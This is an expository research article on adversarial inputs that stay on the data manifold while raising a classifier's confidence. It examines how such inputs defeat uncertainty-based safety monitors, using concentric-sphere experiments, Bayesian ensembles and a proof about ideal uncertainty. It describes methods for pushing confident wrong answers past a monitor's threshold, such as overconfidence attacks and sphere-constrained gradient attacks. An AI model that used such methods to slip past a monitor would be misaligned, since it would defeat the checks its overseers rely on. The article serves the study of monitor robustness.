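# Adversarial inputs that raise a model's confidence while staying on the data manifold, and what they mean for uncertainty-based safety monitors

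## Confidence, uncertainty monitors and the data manifold

An adversarial input is one deliberately chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers first reported such inputs for deep neural networks in 2013, and no general remedy has appeared since. Some defences rely on the model's own uncertainty. An uncertainty monitor lets the model act when its uncertainty is low; otherwise it withholds the answer, calls a human or switches to a safe action. This approach rests on the assumptions that adversarial inputs differ from the training data and that models are less certain on unfamiliar inputs. An attacker can undermine these assumptions with inputs that resemble real data but that the model gets wrong while reporting high confidence.

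### Confidence and the threshold rule

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural-network classifier first computes one number z for each class. A function called the softmax then turns these numbers into positive values that add up to one:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these values is the model's confidence. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9 and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. Nothing in the formula measures how closely the input resembles the training data. Some researchers object to reading these values as probabilities, but *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) argues that a monitor only needs them to rank wrong answers below right ones.

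Given such a score, the monitor accepts the answer if the score is at least a threshold θ and abstains otherwise. *SelectiveNet* (2019) traces this "reject option" to work by Chow in 1957. It also counts the plain softmax score among the best indicators of certainty then available for a trained network.

Coverage and selective risk measure how well a monitor works. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the model's error rate on those inputs. If a monitor accepts 8,000 of 10,000 images and the model errs on 80 of those, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 1%, regardless of how the model would have done on the other 2,000. Raising θ usually lowers both. Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a procedure that uses a labelled sample to pick θ so that selective risk stays below a chosen target with high probability. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs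 in ten classes, with a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of images. For a target of 1%, the monitor accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the network erred on 0.92% of the accepted images.

That guarantee holds only for inputs drawn independently from the same distribution as the labelled sample. An attacker does not draw inputs at random, so a selective risk of 1% does not limit how often an attacker succeeds.

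Breast-cancer screening shows what such a monitor might do in ordinary work. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed that software should decide the mammograms on which it is highly certain and refer the rest to a radiologist. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch trial of a similar scheme on 41,469 past examinations. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used half of the data to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. Their model gave each examination a probability of malignancy and a separate uncertainty score, because Verboom said that deep networks tend to be overconfident and the probability alone is not always a good guide to certainty. When the uncertainty was low, as it was for 38% of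 examinations, the model alone decided whether to recall the woman. Two radiologists read the rest. Per 1,000 examinations, the scheme would have recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 if two radiologists had read every examination. These results are good, but none of the examinations had been tampered with.

### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

The Dutch group's uncertainty score was an entropy, a standard measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability. For a prediction p it is

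H(p) = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c)

in bits. With two classes, entropy is one bit when each class has probability 0.5, and it falls to zero as one class approaches certainty.

A prediction can have high entropy for two reasons. The input may be ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not reduce it. The model may also lack the knowledge to decide because its training data contained few or no similar inputs. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. A single network with fixed weights gives only one prediction per input, so it cannot distinguish the two. A Bayesian neural network can, at least in principle, because it averages the predictions of many networks whose weights are all plausible given the training data. These networks agree on an input when the training data are enough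 to determine the prediction.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys ways to obtain the ensemble members. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, trained from different random starting weights. Dropout sampling runs the input through a single network repeatedly, switching off a random selection of its units each time. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle moving through the space of possible weights, and given enough time, the weights it visits follow the exact distribution prescribed by Bayes' rule. HMC requires so much computation that researchers use it mainly as a reference for checking faster methods. The results of those methods often differ substantially from HMC's, and dropout sampling tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

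Whatever the source of the members, the entropy of their averaged prediction splits into two parts:

predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Expected entropy is the average of the ensemble members' entropies, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the expected entropy, and represents epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain mutual information as the amount one would learn about the right weights from the true label. If the members already agree, one would learn little from the label.

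Suppose that an ensemble of two networks sorts photographs into cats and dogs. The table gives the quantities, in bits, for three photographs.

| Photograph | Members' probabilities for "cat" | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An animal too blurred to identify | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| An animal unlike any in the training data | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
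| A dog that both members label a cat | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The blurred animal and the unfamiliar one have the same averaged prediction and the same predictive entropy. Only their mutual information differs, because each member gives the classes roughly equal probability for the blurred photograph, while the members make confident, opposite predictions for the unfamiliar animal. A monitor with a threshold on mutual information would therefore flag the unfamiliar animal without flagging every blurred picture.

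The mislabelled dog passes either test. Its numbers are identical to those of an ordinary cat that both members label correctly at 0.99, so any threshold strict enough to reject the dog also rejects the cat. Smith and Gal point out that, in general, mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because neither part of the sum can be negative. An attacker who lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits therefore also limits the mutual information to at most 0.08 bits, without attacking it separately.

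Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, doubt that the decomposition uses the right two measures, and that total uncertainty divides into a sum at all. For example, if the two members put "cat" at 0.3 and 0.7, they favour opposite answers, yet the mutual information is only 0.12 bits. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance, and that existing estimators drop to near-random performance once the data contain real ambiguity. Gillis and Trappenberg regard the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and epistemic under another. They also review replacement measures that compare the members pair by pair. These may well detect disagreement better,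 but they don't help with the mislabelled dog, because they are all zero when the members agree.

### Support, density and the data manifold

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 by 32 pixels. Almost no choice of 3,072 numbers gives anything that a person would call a photograph. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which pixel values are drawn at random until a natural image appears, which for all practical purposes would never happen. Real images also vary smoothly, so one can always deform an image slightly and still have an image. The manifold hypothesis combines these observations. It holds that data with D coordinates lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. The dimension of that surface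 is roughly the number of independent ways the data can vary.

*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) gives a reason to expect this in images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so for each pair of neighbours, the data lie near a surface on which the two values are equal. It also cites a finding by Carlsson and colleagues that three-by-three pixel patches, which have nine values each, cluster around a two-dimensional surface. Estimates for whole images are also low, at around 10 to 20 dimensions for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. The hypothesis is still an idealisation. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that real data may only cluster around such a surface, and that its dimension may vary from place to place.

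"On the manifold" can mean that an input could occur or that it occurs often. The inputs that could occur make up the distribution's support, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe intuitively as the "smallest set of probability 1", and density measures how often they occur. *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps* (2024) uses the term "internal density" for how probability is spread along the manifold, with zero density everywhere else. A mammogram of a rare tumour lies within the support but in a region of low density.

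Selective risk weights each error by the density of its input, so a confident mistake that would arise once in a hundred million cases barely affects it. An attacker can use any input in the distribution's support, so a mistake's rarity in ordinary use is no protection if the attacker can find it. Density still affects how much a successful attack undermines the theory behind monitors. Training data are sparse where density is low, so a good model should be uncertain there, and a confident error is more serious where training examples are plentiful.

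### Keeping an input on the manifold

Nobody has an equation for the manifold of real photographs, so experimenters who want to keep an attack on the manifold have used three substitutes for it.

One way to be certain whether an input is on the manifold is to invent the data, so that the process that generates them is known. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, drew points from two spheres with a common centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and had networks classify which sphere each point belonged to. An attack that holds the distance from the centre constant stays within the data's support and cannot change the true answer. Density is also uniform over each sphere, so no point on a sphere is rarer than another. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built an image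 dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, slants, scales and rotates at random. Their attacker can change only the program's settings. It is unclear how far results on invented data carry over to natural data.

Another way is to let a generative model learn the manifold from examples. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, its position in the latent space, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. The attacker alters the list instead of the pixels. On real images, Stutz and colleagues let each of ten latent numbers change by at most 0.3. They also trained a separate generative model for each class to keep the true label from changing. If an attack turned a 5 into a real 6, the network would be correct to read it as a 6. They count an altered image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label is still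 the most probable one under the true distribution of the data.

A learned manifold may differ from the true one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that even an encoder and decoder that reproduce every real image perfectly do not necessarily identify the manifold. Some latent positions correspond to no real image, and the decoder may turn them into something off the manifold. Accurate reconstruction is also an unreliable test of whether an input lies on the manifold, because the pair may reproduce some inputs that lie off it. Stutz and colleagues concede that some of the letters they obtained using a learned manifold, such as one misshapen A, do not strictly belong to the true manifold.

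The remaining substitute is to search unaltered real data for cases on which the model is confidently wrong. The Dutch screening study contains one. RSNA shows the mammogram of a 52-year-old woman with an early, non-invasive cancer that the model scored as probably benign, with an uncertainty low enough to count as certain. Under the hybrid scheme, no radiologist would have seen it. A case found this way is certainly real, but the search is limited to cases already in the data, and the true label may be harder to establish than it looks. One of the two radiologists who originally read this mammogram had also passed the breast as normal.

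### Why a small change is not enough

Most work on adversarial examples instead uses norm-bounded attacks, which may change an input in any direction as long as the size of the change stays within a limit. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person can hardly see the difference, but the altered image may still be unrealistic.

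The limit, however, restricts only the distance from one particular image. It doesn't involve a generating process or a learned model of the data, so an image within the limit can still be off the manifold. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, nearly every direction leads off a 20-dimensional surface. If the surface is locally flat, on average only about 0.65% of a random step's squared length lies along it. Stutz and colleagues give an example from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which certain background pixels never vary. An image that changes one of those pixels even slightly has probability zero under the data distribution. Observations like this underlie the common view that adversarial examples in general are off the manifold. An image can also stay on the manifold while changing far more than any usual limit allows. For example, rotating a letter by twenty degrees switches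 many pixels from black to white but keeps it on the manifold of rotated letters.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers an explanation of why small unrestricted changes so easily produce confident errors. The researchers gradually adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with confidence above 0.9, then estimated how many dimensions a large set of such images spans. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. This measure counts directions of variation, so it would also be high for a thin set that extends in every direction. A second estimate, based on distances between nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 compared with about 20, so the gap is large by both methods. A set that extends in nearly all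 directions passes close to almost any image, so a small change of the right kind moves the image into the set.

Most of the images they collected look like plain noise to a person, so an ordinary softmax score can be high even for inputs far from the training data. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for a Bayesian neural network. A step in pixel space, in the direction that changes uncertainty fastest, produced a noisy-looking digit with low predictive entropy. Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty might fix these failures, because the inputs are unlike anything in the training data. An input on the manifold may have no such difference to detect.

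### Changing the answer and raising confidence

An attacker may aim to change the model's answer or to raise its confidence in a wrong answer. Experiments often measure only whether the answer changed, which does not show whether a monitor would have failed. Stutz and colleagues use a typical attack, which increases the network's error step by step and stops as soon as the predicted label changes. With two classes, the label changes where both have probability 0.5, so unless the last step is large, the input ends up near that boundary and the prediction's entropy is close to one bit. A monitor with any sensible threshold rejects such an input.

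An attack that continues past the decision boundary is more dangerous. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a model with several members, disagreement first grows while the prediction flips from right to wrong, then shrinks as the wrong class pulls ahead of the others. Smith and Gal observe that many attacks maximise the probability of a wrong class, which lowers the entropy as a side effect. One attack may produce both a wrong prediction and low uncertainty, but its success at each has to be measured separately.

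Only an attack that succeeds in raising confidence in a wrong answer is sure to defeat the monitor. The monitor's decision depends only on the score, so the system acts on a wrong answer once its score passes the threshold. The attacker doesn't need to have caused the error. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a crowd-counting camera that undercounts in bad light. An "overconfidence attack" on it just removes the warning that the count is unreliable.

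The case for using a monitor against such an attacker rests on uncertainty rising as inputs move away from the training data. Antorán and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as arising when a model makes predictions for points off the training manifold, and they plot it growing with distance from the data on a small two-dimensional problem. Smith and Gal likewise expect both predictive entropy and mutual information to rise on inputs far from the manifold of natural images. If this is right, a threshold on uncertainty can catch attacks that leave the manifold, but the argument does not cover attacks that stay on it.

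## Two concentric spheres: errors on a manifold that is known exactly

Gilmer and colleagues used two concentric spheres as the data manifold, so an experimenter can be certain that an attack has stayed on it. Their network made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attacker could still find points on the spheres that it misclassified. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) then tested whether Bayesian inference makes a model uncertain at such points.

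### The manifold attack

Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3 with equal probability. The spheres share a centre, and the point's class is the sphere it lies on. The researchers generated each point by drawing 500 independent values from a normal distribution and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1 or 1.3. Comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point correctly. No input is ambiguous, so the task has no aleatoric uncertainty, and all points on one sphere are equally far from the other.

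The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and was trained on 50 million random points. It classified 10 million new points from each sphere without an error.

The manifold attack starts from one correctly classified point x of radius r and repeats two steps. It computes the direction in which a small change would most increase the probability of the wrong class, and moves the point a short way in that direction. The moved point has usually left the sphere, so the attack then puts it back by rescaling it:

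x ← r · x / ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the point's length. A point from the inner sphere whose length has grown to 1.004, for example, has all its coordinates divided by 1.004. The rescaling cancels any progress towards the other sphere and keeps only the movement along the starting one, so the point remains a possible input with its original true label.

Gilmer and colleagues ran the attack in two versions. One stopped at the first misclassified point, on average 0.18 from the start. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 random points is about 1.25 apart, so an average input is much nearer to an error than to any other point in a test set of that size. But this version of the attack ends just past the decision boundary, where a monitor would reject the result.

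The other version continued until the probability of the wrong class stopped rising, however far the point had moved. These errors could pass a monitor. The researchers plotted the network's predictions on a flat slice through the centre, spanned by two of these worst-case points, to see how large the affected region was. The network assigned the entire outer circle on that slice to the inner sphere, although its predictions on random slices looked almost perfect.

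The errors appeared only in high dimensions. In two dimensions, 100 training points were enough to train a network with no visible errors, and the attack found none up to about 60 dimensions. *Distance Learner* (2022), a later study of classifiers that predict distances to a manifold, also found adversarial examples on concentric spheres despite observing no errors on ordinary samples.

The attacker could find errors without leaving the manifold, but errors off the manifold were closer. When the search also included the space between the spheres, the nearest point that the network assigned to the outer sphere had a radius of 1.07 and was 0.08 from an average inner point. That is about half the distance to an error on the inner sphere itself.

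### How error rate limits distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on a high-dimensional sphere even a small share of errors must come close to most points. Let p be a model's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least 0.5, and let d be the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √d

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For an error rate of 1%, p is 0.99 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so the average distance is at most about 0.10.

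The proof relies on an older result in geometry. Of all regions that cover a given share of a sphere, the one farthest from a random point on average is a cap, meaning the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. A model's error region, whatever its shape, is therefore on average at least as close to a random point as a cap of the same size. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as the pole. The cap containing 1% of the sphere begins where the coordinate along that direction reaches 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10, and a typical point has to move only about that far to enter it. On an ordinary globe, by contrast, a cap with 1% of the surface extends just 11.5 degrees from the pole, and its nearest edge is 1.27 radii from the equator.

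Pushing errors farther away requires a very large improvement in accuracy. To roughly double the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21, a model has to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

The proof holds however the model produced the errors, so it also applies to a region made up only of errors that a monitor accepts. Suppose a monitor has 80% coverage on the inner sphere and a selective risk of 1%. Accepted errors then cover 0.8% of the sphere, and a random point is on average at most about 0.11 from the nearest one. Abstaining on a fifth of the inputs barely increases the distance to these dangerous errors.

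A real network's errors could be much closer to most points than the theorem's maximum distance if they were scattered in small pieces across the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on three architectures, the largest with over 29 million parameters, at many stages of training and with different amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. The network with no observed errors seems to have fallen somewhat short of it. Zero errors in 10 million points imply, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. At any rate that low, a cap would be at least 0.22 away on average, but the attack needed a distance of only 0.18.

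A classifier that cuts at radius 1.15 makes no errors on the spheres, so an attacker confined to them can't find an adversarial example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) summarises the spheres paper as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier, but the theorem doesn't imply this. Given the theorem, explaining why models are vulnerable comes down to explaining why a small amount of error remains.

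### Wrong coefficients that cancel

For a partial answer, Gilmer and colleagues turned to a network simple enough to analyse by hand. It has one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here z is the input after a rotation, and the α values are coefficients that depend on the trained weights. The network classifies the input as "inner" when the sum is below 1 and "outer" when it is above. It makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. A coefficient above 1 causes errors on the inner sphere, and one below 0.59 causes errors on the outer sphere.

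This network learned a perfect boundary when it kept receiving fresh training points. When trained on a fixed set of one million points, it learned an imperfect one, although it again made no errors on 20 million random samples. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the imperfection. The text of the final version gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. An earlier version gave the second pair of numbers for the million-point network but labelled the same figure as showing a network trained on 100,000 points, so the two counts may belong to different training sets. Most of the coefficients were wrong by either count. The error rates are extrapolations that use a normal approximation far out in its tail, where the researchers were unsure of its accuracy.

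A made-up example shows how so many wrong coefficients can give right answers. If half of them are 1.1 and the other half are 0.5, all 500 are outside the permitted range. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group, so the sum is about 0.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. On the outer sphere, the sum is about 1.35. Random points therefore almost never fall on the wrong side of 1. But an attacker can move an inner point so that more of its squared length lies in the directions with coefficient 1.1, and the sum reaches 1 when these directions hold five-sixths of it. The point has to move about 0.36 along the sphere to get there.

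Ordinary training does not correct this and may even cause it. In another run, the researchers started training from a perfect solution. The average loss on the test set fell while the worst-case loss rose steeply, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. The training objective rewards better scores on typical points, where the errors from wrong coefficients cancel out.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built a still simpler flawed classifier for the spheres. It computes a point's length from only 490 of the 500 coordinates, yet its accuracy on test data is close to 100%. An attacker can turn any point on the outer sphere into an error by moving its length into the ten ignored coordinates. This attack doesn't work on the inner sphere, where the length the classifier computes can never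 exceed 1. But an attacker can increase the ignored coordinates of an inner point until it lies on the outer sphere, which takes a change of about 0.7 for a typical point. The true label changes, but the classifier's output stays the same, as would any confidence or uncertainty score computed from it, so no threshold on such a score could separate the new point from the old one.

### Bayesian inference on the spheres

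In these examples, many decision boundaries fit the training data, and the network learns one of them. A Bayesian model should average over the possible boundaries and become uncertain where they disagree. Bekasov and Murray tested this with logistic regression on the squares of the coordinates rather than with deep networks. The model's boundary is an ellipsoid, like the quadratic network's, but with its axes fixed in advance. They regarded this as a test of inference methods in a case simple enough to understand before applying them to all the weights of a network. The labels contain no noise, so any uncertainty left in a correct model is epistemic.

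They trained on 1,000 points in 500 dimensions and validated on 100,000. A model fitted with a single best set of weights made no validation errors, but it misclassified some points on the spheres with more than 99% confidence. A penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not help because a perfect boundary between noiseless classes requires large weights.

The attack again moved points along their sphere, this time to maximise the wrong class's probability in the ensemble's averaged prediction. Highly confident models have nearly flat outputs, which give a gradient-based search no direction to follow, so a model can look robust only because the search fails. Bekasov and Murray therefore guided the search at first with a related quantity that doesn't flatten out. Each ensemble in the table had 1,000 members. For the last column, they drew a second ensemble by the same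 method and tested it on the points found by attacking the first.

| Method | Average probability of the true class, validation points | Highest probability of the wrong class under attack | Wrong-class probability from a second ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best weights, with penalty | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
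| Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Variational inference, hierarchical | 0.978 | 0.678 | 0.561 |
| MCMC with a prior suited to the symmetry | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

MCMC, the family of sampling methods that includes HMC, was the most faithful inference method in the comparison. Its ensemble still gave the wrong answer under attack, but with a probability of only 0.558 (a predictive entropy of 0.99 bits). A monitor that required a confidence of 0.9 would have rejected this input. It would also have accepted most ordinary inputs. The ensemble gave the true class an average probability of 0.976 on validation points, so at least 76% of them would pass. The on-manifold errors thus came with high uncertainty when the inference was accurate. The attack also depended on the particular weights in the ensemble. A newly drawn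 ensemble gave the same points a wrong-class probability of 0.205, so it classified them correctly.

The members of the bootstrap ensemble mostly agreed on the wrong answer, so the spread among their predictions gave little sign of the error. Each member is trained on a different random resample of the training data, and this spread is often used to approximate Bayesian uncertainty. A second bootstrap ensemble was almost as confident in the wrong answer, so an attacker could prepare the input on a copy trained the same way, without access to the deployed model.

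The Laplace approximation failed in the opposite direction, leaving the model uncertain about every input, including the attacker's points. It fits a normal distribution to the weights by matching the curvature at their most probable value. With noiseless data and few restrictions on the weights, many steep boundaries fit equally well, so the true distribution is flat near its peak and the fitted one is far too wide. A monitor using this approximation would be safe, but it would let the model act on almost no inputs.

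Variational inference, which uses optimisation to fit a simpler distribution to the true one, came surprisingly close to MCMC, even though it almost ruled out the large weights that give the steepest and most accurate boundaries. The hierarchical version represented those weights better, but its worst error rose from 0.606 to 0.678. How well a method approximated the distribution of weights was therefore a poor guide to its performance under attack, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a monitor by the quality of its inference.

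The best result, in the last row of the table, came from a prior that allows the weights to share a common value, as they do when the boundary is a sphere. With this prior, the attack found no point where the wrong class was more probable, and ordinary confidence returned to 1.000. Bekasov and Murray chose the prior because they knew the problem was symmetric. Gal and Smith (2018) extend this idea in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, arguing that an ideal model with rotation invariance built in would have no such errors.

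The attack figures are lower bounds, because a stronger attack might have found more confident errors. This matters most for MCMC and variational inference, where the search was unstable and Bekasov and Murray reduced its step size by a factor of 100. The search stopped after ten iterations without noticeable improvement, and smaller steps make an early stop more likely.

### A test set with no errors in it

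A designer who tunes a monitor on a test set looks for a threshold that separates wrong answers from right ones, but the test set for the spheres contains no wrong answers. Under Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure for choosing a threshold, every value would meet the target, including one that accepts everything. With that threshold, the measured coverage would be 100% and the measured selective risk zero, but the monitor would still accept the attacker's inputs.

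More testing would hardly help, because at an error rate of 10⁻¹¹ the designer would expect one error in every 100 billion random points.

A suitable threshold may still exist. In Bekasov and Murray's experiment, the most confident error found for the bootstrap ensemble had a probability of 0.961. A threshold of 0.97 would have rejected it, and the rounded average of 1.000 on validation points implies that at least 98% of them would have passed. But the validation data give no reason to choose 0.97 over 0.6. The designer can find one only by attacking the model, and a stronger attack might find an error above the chosen threshold.

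Some researchers try to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by random sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, worked with small language models and a precisely specified distribution of inputs. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's ordinary scores, and both did better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking the event into a series of less unlikely steps. It notes that even failures this rare eventually happen when a model is used on a large enough scale. Methods like these could estimate an error rate where random sampling finds no errors. The quadratic network's estimated rate would be extremely low, but its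 errors would be just as easy to reach.

### How far the spheres resemble real data

The theorem depends on the data being uniformly distributed over a sphere, and real images are not distributed that way. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a counterexample in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found a region containing 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59 from the others. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So for digits, a small error rate does not force errors to be as close as the network's were.

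Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, reached a similar conclusion for CIFAR-10. They searched for an error region that would expand as little as possible under attacks within the usual limit of 8/255. The best region they found covered 14% of images before expansion and 29% after. A leading robust classifier of the time had an error rate of 13% on ordinary images and 53% under attack. The kind of geometry found on the spheres cannot explain the gap between 29% and 53%.

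There is also a theoretical reason real data might be easier to defend. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies a small volume and the classes are well separated, but they gave no general way to find one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured image classes at several resolutions and found that the classes occupied tiny volumes, which shrank as resolution rose. The earlier impossibility theorems are therefore uninformative for such data. The 192 networks they trained still became easier to attack at higher resolution, and they leave open whether the data or the networks are the cause.

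A link between error rate and distance reappears in photographs once noise is added. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that the rate at which a network misclassifies randomly perturbed copies of an image is a fairly good predictor of the distance from that image to the nearest error. But the noisy copies are not natural photographs, so this result provides little evidence about errors on the manifold.

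Even on the spheres, the errors are partly due to the networks usually used. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors there, with or without an attacker, and needs only a modest amount of data. The method connects points that are closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, which links nearly all the points on the inner sphere to one another and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated.

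Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced a related failure to the constant term in a network's last layer. Earlier work had moved every training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere, and the trained network misclassified all of them. Bachmann and colleagues analysed idealised networks of infinite width and showed that the output at the moved point is the original output multiplied by the ratio of the radii, plus a correction that depends on the constant term. If the correction is small, a point moved from the inner sphere to the outer one keeps its old answer, which is now wrong, with a score about 1.3 times as large. A sufficiently large constant term removed the effect, and they question whether the effect has much relevance to realistic data, where direction carries information about the class.

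On-manifold errors look less severe on another synthetic dataset, which is less symmetric than the spheres. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated images of curves and trained a network on 66 million of them to tell whether a curve crosses itself. Their attacker could change only the numbers that generate the curve, and they recomputed the true label after every change. The most effective attack of this kind reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 94.8%, whereas an unrestricted attack on the pixels reduced it to 12.86%. The on-manifold errors tended to be curves close to the true boundary, which also look ambiguous to people. The spheres have no such borderline inputs, so every error there is a clear mistake. On the curves, a model could reasonably report high uncertainty for many of the attacker's successes, but the accuracy figures do not show whether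 this network did.

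## A proof that ideal uncertainty leaves no adversarial examples, and what it assumes

Bekasov and Murray got their best result on the spheres from a prior that suited the problem's symmetry. Gal and Smith had proved a general version of this idea earlier the same year. They showed that a Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples if it is right about every input whose label the training data and the problem's symmetries determine, and uncertain about every other input. They stress that they did not prove that such a network exists.

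### The conditions

The theorem concerns a model with two classes and a single output p, the probability of class 1. For a tolerance ε, such as 0.1, the model confidently predicts class 1 if p is above 1 − ε and class 0 if p is below ε. An input counts as adversarial if the model is confident about it even though it lies far from the training data, or if it results from a small change to a confidently classified input that makes the model confident in the other class. A mistake at p = 0.6 does not count, so the theorem concerns only errors that would pass a monitor with a confidence threshold of 1 − ε.

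The training data must be unambiguous, meaning that no input appears with both labels.

The model must also share the data's invariances, which are changes to an input that don't change its label, such as shifting a digit slightly or rotating a point around the centre of the spheres. Gal and Smith apply every such change to every training input to define an augmented training set, which may be infinite and is used only in the proof. The model's output must be continuous and must equal exactly 1 on every augmented input of class 1 and 0 on every one of class 0. In a Bayesian network, each member of the ensemble must fit the augmented set this well.

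The remaining condition sets a minimum uncertainty away from the augmented training points. Because the model's output is continuous, each of these points has a ball around it in which p stays less than ε from the correct value. Outside all these balls, the mutual information between the prediction and the weights must exceed H(ε), the entropy of a prediction that gives one class probability ε. For ε = 0.1, that is 0.47 bits. If every member of the ensemble is certain of its own answer, more than a tenth of them must contradict the rest to exceed this level. If the members are less certain, even more must disagree.

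### The proof

Every possible input is either inside at least one ball or outside all of them.

Inside a ball, p is within ε of the label at the centre, so the model confidently predicts the centre's class. A change that keeps the input in the ball cannot reverse the prediction. Balls of opposite classes cannot overlap, because p at a shared point would have to be both above 0.9 and below 0.1.

Outside the balls, the argument uses the fact that mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy:

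H(p) ≥ mutual information > H(ε)

With two classes, an entropy above H(ε) means p lies between ε and 1 − ε. The model is then not confident in either class, so the input cannot be adversarial.

Read strictly, the conditions contradict each other at the edge of the balls for any continuous model. Continuity forces the entropy there to be at most H(ε), but the edge counts as outside, where the mutual information must be greater than H(ε). This is easy to fix, because the proof still works if the predictive entropy outside the balls is only required to be at least H(ε).

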